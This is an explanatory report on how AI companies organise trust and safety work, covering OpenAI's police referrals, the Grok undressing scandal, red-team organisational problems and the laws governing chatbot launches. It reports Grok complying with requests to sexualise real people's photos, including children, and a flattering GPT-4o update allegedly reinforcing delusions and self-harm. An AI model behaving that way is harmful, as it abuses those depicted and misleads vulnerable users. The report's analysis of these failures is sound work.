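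The number is small for a product that had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, equal to one referral for every four million of them. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI refers too few violent users, because US law requires companies to report child abuse material they know about, and it is usually easier to judge an image than to judge whether a user intends violence.

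A referral count is hard to interpret without the number of flagged accounts. Suppose two companies each refer 200 users to the police, one from 1,000 flagged accounts and the other from 100,000. The second company may be much more reluctant to call the police, or its classifier may flag far more harmless text, such as crime fiction. Data on what the police found could help show which explanation is right. If they found a real plan behind half of the second company's referrals, its investigators were probably choosing well, although they may also have left many dangerous people unreported. A rise in referrals would be as ambiguous as a rise in reported incidents, and could also result from a lower threshold for referral.

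OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals help. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so this referral isn't one of the 200 from the third quarter.

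The Brazilian case may have saved a child's life, but it is unresolved. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked replies that could show that a threat was part of a story the chatbot had proposed, or that the chatbot had encouraged a real plan. A company might want to withhold replies that embarrass it, so it should commit in advance to sending both sides of the conversation.

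The outcomes of police referrals are hard to collect, even when the company and police both want to share them. Police may not tell the company what they found. If they visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or bothered a harmless person. The company can more easily count known attacks by users whom its staff had reviewed and decided not to refer.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and an update every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but hasn't said which data. The report would be most useful if it followed accounts through the whole process, showing how many were flagged by software, escalated by reviewers, and banned or referred to the police, and what the police found. It should also include the number of successful appeals and the number of banned users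 who came back. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, which the law professor Geist (2026) wrote soon after the shooting, argues for putting openness ahead of more reports to the police. Even if companies do report more, they need some openness, because without these figures nobody can tell whether more reporting helps.

### The case for a lower threshold

The police can combine a company's warning with information the company doesn't have. In Tumbler Ridge they knew about the mental health visits and the guns. A report from OpenAI might have affected whether they returned the guns, or led them to ask the family what was going on. It might also have changed nothing, since the police already had reasons for concern.

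A ban does very little to protect potential victims, because the user loses one tool but remains just as angry and well armed. If reviewers believe that someone may be preparing an attack, closing the account without telling anyone protects the company's product more than it protects the public.

The possible harms are also unequal. An unnecessary visit from a careful police officer is frightening and humiliating, but a school shooting kills children. On this view, a company should accept many unnecessary visits to prevent one attack.

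### The case against it

Loosening the rule for police referrals can greatly increase the number of unnecessary visits. In an invented example, investigators review 10,000 escalated accounts a year, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, they refer 200 accounts, including four of the ten. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including eight of the ten. The extra 1,800 referrals include four more attackers and 1,796 people who were never going to attack anyone.

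Some of those visits will go wrong, because armed officers who expect a killer may meet someone who is confused, psychotic or holding a kitchen knife. If one unnecessary visit in 1,000 ends with a serious injury, the looser rule leads to about two serious injuries a year. That may be justified if the police stop most of the four extra attacks, but not if they usually find nothing and leave. The right threshold therefore depends partly on the quality of the local police, and a company that operates worldwide will have users in countries where the police themselves are dangerous.

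A low threshold for police referrals also invites abuse. Hoaxers already use fake emergency calls to send armed police to other people's homes, a practice known as swatting. Someone with access to an ex-partner's ChatGPT account could type a few threats to get OpenAI to report the ex-partner to the police.

People who are afraid of being reported may stop asking for help. A new mother may have unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby that frighten her and that she has no intention of acting on. If she believes that describing them to a chatbot could bring the police, she may tell no one. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Al-Sibai reported that people were "incensed". Their anger doesn't prove that anyone in distress stopped asking for help, but OpenAI could check whether conversations about distress became less common after the disclosure.

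This worry is strongest for self-harm. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The number of cases is another reason not to refer them. An estimated 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so referring even 1% of them would mean 12,000 police visits a week. For most of these users, a crisis line or a trusted contact is a better first response, although someone who has just taken an overdose needs an ambulance.

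The Tumbler Ridge case supports a narrower change than reporting violent talk in general. A company could stop requiring signs that an attack is close, while still requiring evidence that a real person means to carry one out, such as efforts to get a weapon or repeated interest in a particular school. If a case falls short of that standard, an investigator could keep it open after the account is banned, look for new accounts, and review the file again after a month or two. This would take more staff time than only banning the account, but it would refer fewer innocent people to the police than lowering the threshold for everyone.

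## Staffing, authority and reporting lines

OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it over the Tumbler Ridge shooting disagree about who decided not to call the police. A company can avoid such disputes by deciding in advance who makes an urgent safety decision, whom that person reports to and who may reverse it. It also needs to settle these questions before a launch and have enough staff to do the work.

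### Central, embedded and outsourced teams

TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* describes two main ways that companies organise trust and safety staff. In one, which most large technology companies have chosen, a central team writes and enforces the rules for every product under a single head, who can speak for users at meetings of senior executives. The weakness of this model is that the team is distant from the products, so managers may come to see it as a cost and an obstacle and stop inviting it to discussions of new features.

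Other companies embed specialists in each product group, where they hear about features early in the design process. But these specialists report to the head of the group, who may care mostly about growth and profit. Separate groups can also end up with contradictory rules.

An AI company can combine embedded staffing with central reporting. For example, a trust and safety specialist could sit with a voice companion's designers every day while the head of trust and safety decides the specialist's pay and promotion. The specialist's career would then not depend on the companion's growth targets.

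The head of trust and safety also needs a suitable manager. According to TSPA, this is usually the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. Reporting to the chief executive signals that the work is a priority. Under the chief operating officer, revenue goals may take precedence, and under the chief legal officer, the team may concentrate on compliance and have little influence on new products. These are practitioners' observations rather than measured effects. A chief executive is also responsible for growth, so even reporting to one gives the team only partial independence.

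Outsourcing helps most with volume and languages. A contractor can supply reviewers who read Tagalog, or clear a backlog of several thousand flagged conversations in a week. But the client decides what contractors may test and whether to renew their contract. A company that outsources review should at least let reviewers contact an employee who can act on urgent cases.

Whichever structure a company chooses, trust and safety staff need to be involved early. The UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* found that companies increasingly bring these teams into product development earlier, although the teams still struggle to prove their value to colleagues. This is understandable, since colleagues don't see the harm that the teams prevent. *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures*, published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, recommends formal safety reviews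 from the start of the design process, with executives taking part.

Early advice is also easier to act on. If a specialist says at the design stage that an AI companion's memories should be easy to delete one by one, the engineers can plan the database that way. If the advice comes after launch, they might have to rebuild the database while millions of people are using it.

Staff also need access to engineers who can change the product. A team that discovers a dangerous pattern of replies on a Friday night cannot wait for the next planning meeting. It could have its own engineers, or an agreement that a product engineer will respond to a serious problem within an hour. It should also be able to tighten a classifier or switch off a feature without asking the manager whose targets depend on that feature.

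### The industry's framework

The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership's *DTSP Best Practices* sets out five commitments. Companies that adopt them agree to consider risks while developing a product, make their rules through a process they can explain, enforce those rules, keep assessing and improving their methods, and publish their policies and report on what they have done.

The framework lists example practices under each commitment, and several concern staffing and authority. A company might involve its trust and safety team early in development, make a particular manager accountable for acting on the team's feedback, and set out how reviewers should escalate complex cases. It should define how the people who enforce the rules relate to the product, legal, communications and public policy departments. The framework also recommends counselling for staff who handle disturbing material, and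 rotations that give them time away from it.

The companies can choose other practices if those suit their products better, so a dating app can use the framework as well as a search engine can. However, none of its example practices gives anyone the power to stop a launch. A company could consult its staff early, name an accountable manager, reject the staff's advice every time and still show that it follows most of the examples.

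The framework also fits AI products imperfectly, because it covers only harmful content or behaviour that a company's policies and terms of service prohibit. An AI company using it would need to write rules for its model's behaviour as well as its users'.

The international standard based on the framework adds a method for checking a company's work. According to eco, a German internet industry association, assessors examine the people, processes and technology behind each commitment. They can do this at three levels of thoroughness, and the right level depends mainly on the size of the organisation and the impact of the product. The standard is free, so its price need not deter small companies. But the ISO/IEC document is meant for internal use and recommendations on public reporting are outside its scope, so a company can find that its escalation system doesn't work without disclosing it.

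### Why red-team findings do or don't change a product

Red teamers often find problems that their companies do not act on. To learn why, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*, all of whom tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Eight were testers inside organisations, including three engineers who tested on top of another job. Two worked for outsourcing firms, five were university researchers, one was a product manager and one was an outside expert on risk. The researchers recruited through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked participants to suggest others. They labelled ideas in the transcripts with 266 codes and grouped these into broader themes.

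Testing often came too late. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before its release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed deadline. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the company's defenders win, because it would save trouble later.

In another case, testers of AI weather forecasting software broke into its backend and paused its sensors. The flaw was in the system's basic architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it. The leadership had been happy with the testers' earlier fake disaster reports, which it thought might work as social media promotion, but it was furious about the break-in and ordered the testers to stop.

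Some organisations tested only what a regulator might punish. One expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. Testing of this kind can change a product, but only enough to remove the listed terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

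Testers were often too junior to press their concerns. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and elsewhere the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. Working closely with developers could also narrow the testing. One researcher said that testers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for the faults its developers expected. This is a reason to supplement embedded staff with occasional tests by outsiders.

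Outside standards seem to give a finding more weight. A tester of a virtual make-up and clothing app said its early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the company under a lot of pressure. A manager can dismiss a tester's opinion more easily than a rejection by Apple. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and studying the people the product could harm, because several testers could describe those people only vaguely.

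The study explains how findings get ignored better than it shows how often this happens. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience of red teaming, and the testers had their own reasons to see managers as obstacles. Nobody traced a set of findings to see which ones led to changes. The researchers note that little earlier work examined the organisational side of red teaming, so these 17 accounts carry more weight than such a small sample normally would.

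### Grok's image-editing release

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account there, and in December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into the network. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a stranger's photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. By late December, users were asking it to put women into bikinis or remove their clothes.

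On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to then. It posted over 4.4 million in the next nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days, beginning on 29 December, and used an AI tool to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Applied to all 4.6 million images, these rates give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

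Because the sample was large and random, sampling error could move the total by only about 30,000 in either direction, and the figure for children could lie between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The classification adds much more uncertainty. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear or swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't examine the requests behind the images. The total therefore includes images of people who had asked for pictures of themselves and of people who never existed, so the number of victims remains unknown.

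In a narrower count, Conger and colleagues looked only for sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 posts, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million such images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, for which Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The teams at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator said that requests to undress people had been frequent since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with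 about 90% of them. In June a user's post about the problem got more than 27 million views.

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team consisted of two or three people, while rivals such as OpenAI had dozens in similar jobs. The team's job was to guard against major dangers such as cyberweapons, so it isn't clear that it was also responsible for image editing. Three of the few senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. One was the head of product safety, according to Gold in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*.

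X could not make up for these gaps. Gold reports that its safety team had little or no control over what Grok posted, and in November X had reportedly laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. X normally found child abuse images by hash matching, which misses newly edited pictures. The rules were adequate, since xAI's policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children.

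Musk put the responsibility on users, writing on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would be treated like people who uploaded it. He later said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" might occasionally produce something unexpected. His statement about underage images covered only naked ones, and CCDH found images of children in bikinis or sexual poses. Asking Grok for a woman in a bikini was also the most obvious way to use the feature and required no hacking.

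X limited the feature to paying users on about 8 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January X stopped Grok's account from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. DW reported that X also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January, but that Grok's own app and website could still make far more explicit pictures. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X.

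Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, and the app climbed into the top ten free iPhone apps. Musk boasted about the rankings. The undressing craze may not have caused the increase, because Musk was also promoting a new model and the scandal gave Grok enormous publicity. But a manager who looked only at the growth figures would have considered the release a success.

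### Whether more staff would have helped

xAI's leadership apparently wanted looser limits. Shortly before the surge, Musk told staff at a meeting that he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator, a source told Gold. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee says Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. xAI answered Gold's questions with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies". Most of these sources are anonymous and some left on bad terms, but their account is consistent with Musk's public complaints about overcautious AI.

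If they are right, a hundred extra reviewers would mostly have sent more warnings to people who had already received several. The speed of the later fix supports this view. The images became much rarer within about two weeks of Musk's post, so xAI evidently had the means to restrict them once it decided to.

More staff could have helped prevent the images of children, which Musk and X both said they opposed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can build a check that looks for a child in a picture and makes the model more cautious. The check slows the product down, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. A larger team might have built and tested one before the release. More staff would probably have done much less for the adult women, because protecting them would have required the leadership to accept a restriction it didn't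 want.

The uncertainty about whom to contact would have been easy to fix. A company needs a published internal contact for urgent warnings, and somebody must answer at any hour. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays. They can have other duties, but a safety team of two or three cannot provide this cover alone.

Grok's output rose from about 35,000 images a day to 490,000 within days, faster than any company could have hired reviewers. Only limiting the feature could have kept the review work manageable, but xAI gave the editing tools to everyone with an account. Releasing them to 1% of accounts first would probably have revealed the same kinds of requests with far fewer victims.

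After the scandal, xAI advertised several new safety jobs, including a manager to handle contact with the police. The new staff will be more useful if at least one of them can switch off image editing without Musk's agreement.

### The power to stop a launch

TSPA observes that safety teams often take part in product reviews without having a veto. OpenAI's testers were in that position when managers overruled their doubts about GPT-4o. A company might reasonably hesitate to give one team a permanent veto, since a team that is blamed for harms but not for delays will tend to block too many launches. It could instead let the head of trust and safety delay any launch for two weeks, which is usually long enough to test a specific concern. After that, only the chief executive could approve the launch, and would have to do so in writing.

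Formal authority doesn't help if people can go around it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode publicly in 2024. Microsoft at first denied the account, then confirmed it.

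OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman told the directors the joint board had cleared three new features of GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, they showed approval for only one of the features.

Both problems have practical remedies. Engineers can build the approval into the software that controls a rollout, so that nobody can release a feature to any outside users until the responsible person has signed off. Directors can receive those records directly instead of relying on an executive's summary. These measures would make it hard to skip the review through haste or confusion.

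A company's board can also hold some of the authority. Since 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay a model's release until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. This makes sense for a major new model, but part-time directors can't examine every update to a chatbot's personality. For routine changes, the board can do more by checking every few months how often managers overruled the safety staff, and why.

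Outside advisory bodies are even less involved in launches. Twitter (now X) formed a council of dozens of expert organisations in 2016 to advise it on safety and rights, and dissolved it in December 2022, soon after Musk bought the company. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about particular posts and recommends changes to content policy. Such groups can improve the rules, but neither of these two was set up to hold back a new feature.

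### Meta's automated reviews

Someone also has to decide which launches get a human review. People had always reviewed nearly all changes to Meta's apps for privacy and safety risks. In 2025, internal documents showed that Meta planned to have AI handle up to 90% of these reviews, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them before launch.

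Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and kept human experts for "novel and complex issues". But NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reports that the documents showed Meta considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Sherman, a Meta executive, described the system differently to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". Sherman said that people write the rules in advance and the system applies them.

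If staff have decided that every new messaging feature for teenagers must be off by default, software can apply that rule more reliably than a tired reviewer, who is then free to work on harder problems. The questionnaire is the weak point, because the people filling it in want to launch and may not recognise a risk it doesn't ask about. For example, a team adding a cheerful personality to a chatbot could answer every question honestly without mentioning emotional dependence.

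Meta could test the arrangement by having people review a random 5% of the launches the system approved, without seeing its decision. If the reviewers would have stopped or changed many of those launches, the system is approving too much. Meta hasn't published such a comparison, so outsiders can't say whether automation has made its products more or less safe. Meta made an exception for the European Union, where legal requirements are stricter, which might allow a rough comparison between regions.

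### Staff who object

OpenAI planned to introduce an adult mode in December 2025 that would allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT, but postponed it. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed the head of its product policy team in January. The executive had objected to the plan internally, fearing that it could harm users and that OpenAI couldn't keep teenagers away from the adult content reliably enough.

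OpenAI said it had dismissed the executive for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that the dismissal was unrelated to any concern the executive had raised. The executive called the accusation completely false. In March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The objections may have contributed to that decision, but the company also had commercial reasons for caution, and age prediction still made mistakes.

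Outsiders cannot tell from this which account of the dismissal is true. Even if OpenAI's account is true, colleagues who saw a prominent critic leave may be afraid to object to the next launch. A company can reduce that fear by having someone outside the usual chain of command, such as a board member, review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a serious safety concern. This review would also protect the company when a dismissal is legitimate.

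Staff need a way to raise a warning above their own manager and get a written answer within a fixed time. They should also be free to speak after they leave. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

Some staff need protection from the material they handle. xAI asked employees who trained Grok to sign a waiver accepting that sexual and violent material might traumatise them. Most organisations in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Testers who are exhausted or about to resign will miss problems, so counselling and limits on exposure also protect users.

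### How little the cases prove about cause

xAI's small safety team may not have caused the harmful images in the Grok scandal. A leader who dislikes restrictions may both hire few safety staff and release a permissive product, in which case enlarging the team would change little. xAI also differed from its rivals in other ways. Most importantly, its chatbot posted its pictures directly to a large social network.

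A bigger team doesn't guarantee a safe launch either. OpenAI had far more safety staff than xAI and still released the flattering version of GPT-4o. But these cases may make trust and safety teams look weaker than they are, because journalists mostly investigate launches that went wrong. If a safety team quietly persuades a product manager to drop a dangerous feature, the public never hears of it.

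Companies could produce better evidence by recording, for each serious warning before a launch, who raised it, who decided what to do, whether the product changed, and what harm followed. After a few dozen launches, they could see whether warnings from embedded staff led to more changes than those from a central team, and how often managers who overruled a warning turned out to be right. Serious failures are too rare for one company to learn much from its own, so several companies would have to pool their results and have an outside researcher check them.

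## What the law requires of a launch

The main laws on consumer AI products place duties on the company, and none gives safety staff the power to stop a launch. The company may have to assess risks before a release or major change, build particular safeguards, report incidents to an authority, or face fines, damages or court orders for harm. It can meet one of these duties and fail another, for example by displaying every crisis line the law requires in its chatbot without assessing the risks of a new memory feature.

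| Law | Products covered | Main duties | Team, process or result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks every year and before critical new features | A process, plus independent compliance officers |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services on which users share content, and search engines, of any size | Assess risks before significant changes; limit illegal content | Mostly a process |
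| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots, from companies of any size | Crisis protocol, disclosure that the chatbot is artificial, protections for minors | Particular safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | The most advanced AI models | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | A process |
| US consumer protection law | Almost anything sold to the public | Avoid deceptive or unfair conduct | A result |

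### Assessments before a change

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services that the European Commission has designated as very large. These services must look for "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to users' mental health, and take measures to reduce them. They must report on this every year and make an extra assessment before deploying a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

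That extra assessment is the closest thing in European platform law to a release gate, but it is a weak one because the company doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch. The company also makes the first judgement about whether a feature's impact is "critical", a word the DSA doesn't define.

The DSA comes closer than the other laws to requiring a trust and safety team. A very large service must have compliance officers who are independent of its operations. Their head reports directly to the company's top management body, can warn it about risks, and cannot be dismissed without its approval. These officers check whether the company obeys the DSA, so a company could appoint them and still have nobody to review flagged conversations at night.

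Britain's Online Safety Act sets no minimum size for the services it covers. A service must assess the risk of illegal content, and the risks to children if they are likely to use it, then update the assessment before any significant change. "Significant" is probably a lower threshold than "critical", the term used in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A forum with 50,000 members that added an AI image editor might need a new assessment in Britain but have no comparable duty under the DSA.

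The British regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice with measures that companies can adopt to meet their duties. According to Ofcom (2026), these include adequately staffed and trained moderation teams. A company may use other measures if they work equally well, so the staffing measure is not mandatory.

### The investigations of X

Both laws faced an early test when X let its users alter strangers' photographs with Grok. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two questions about Grok: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it sent the Commission a special report before deploying features with a critical impact.

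X's annual reports suggest that the answer to the first question may be no. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service run by xAI, but Vergnolle concluded from the corporate and technical links between them that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission has not ruled on that argument, and its investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

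Ofcom hasn't reached a decision either. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, says the regulator will now concentrate on X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see age-restricted pornography. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children without ruling on whether X had broken the law. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

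If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its remaining duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more. If a serious breach continues, a court can order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

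These cases are slow, but X restricted Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before either regulator could reach a decision. Journalists and other governments were also pressing X, so the restrictions can't be credited to Ofcom alone. They came too late for people whose photographs were already circulating, and an assessment in December might have helped those people more than any fine.

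### Chatbots outside social networks

Grok's public account was easy to bring under these laws because it posted on a social network. Private chatbot conversations are harder to cover. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites. The Act also requires age checks on services that publish AI-generated pornography. A companion chatbot that only talks privately to one user may fall outside these categories.

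That gap affected the Grok case. In January, Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI itself. In February, it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app because of how the Act applies to chatbots. That month, the UK government promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's illegal content duties. That change would not cover legal but harmful conversations, such as those that feed an adult's delusion.

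The DSA has a similar gap, although a chatbot with web search may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. Designation would require OpenAI to assess risks to mental health and to children. A small companion app wouldn't have to do this, even if its users were intensely attached to it.

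The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a social network. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and a ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. But a company that builds an ordinary companion app on somebody else's model still has no general duty under the Act to test how the app affects lonely users.

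For the voice companion described earlier, the law would therefore require much less than the company's own plan. If the companion offers only private conversations to adults, it might need no risk assessment under the DSA or the Online Safety Act. The company would have to tell users in the EU that the companion is artificial, and California would require a protocol for suicidal users. None of these rules would require the month-long trial with volunteers or the limit of 1,000 conversations a day.

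### California's companion law

SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The definition depends on what the product can do, so a general assistant might qualify even if its maker never markets it as a companion.

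One condition in SB 243 works like a launch requirement. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must also publish the protocol. But the law doesn't set a minimum for how well the protocol must work, so companies whose protocols worked in 60% and 99% of test conversations could both say they had one.

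The chatbot must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. A three-hour reminder is easy to build and check, but it doesn't help a teenager whose conversation becomes dangerous after 20 minutes.

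From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be as hard to interpret as a count of police referrals. Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared the bill would effectively ban minors from using companion chatbots.

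SB 53, which California also passed in 2025, addresses catastrophic risks. Developers of the most advanced models must generally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model when that causes death or injury. A chatbot update that flattered millions of people would not normally qualify, although it could harm more people than many incidents that do.

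### Federal inquiries

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general, including false claims to have run safety tests.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for effects on children before and after release. The order was part of an industry study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting wrongdoing. By October 2026 it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law.

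### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and also named Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance. Several of its allegations concern the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the flattering update:

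- OpenAI moved the launch forward to come out a day before a Google model.
- It spent one week on an evaluation that should have taken months.
- Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.
- OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while undermining that testing for profit.

These are unproven allegations. Florida bases its account of the launch partly on press reports, including an employee's remark that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of the preparedness team also said the testing was "squeezed". OpenAI told The Washington Post in 2024 that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

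Even if Florida proves that the tests were rushed, it will still have to connect the rush to the injuries. The preparedness team tested for catastrophic risks, so more weeks of those tests might not have revealed that the model could encourage a suicidal teenager. Florida would have a stronger case if it could show that staff had asked for time to study that kind of harm and been refused.

The deception claim avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on what OpenAI told customers about its testing. A company that promises little about safety is less exposed to such claims, so Florida also argues that offering a dangerous product without adequate testing is unfair in itself.

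OpenAI had the case moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors in the state off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state also wants to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

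Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by seeming agreeable and compassionate, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Like Florida, they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

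OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In the statement quoted by *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it pointed to its parental controls and break reminders and asked for industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate the August release of ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the current version may be no safer. Common Sense Media's test gives that claim some support, but it can't show what caused earlier injuries.

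OpenAI has made broader legal arguments in private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. If courts agree, people harmed by a chatbot could not rely on the rules that make manufacturers liable for a defective design. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, however, expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

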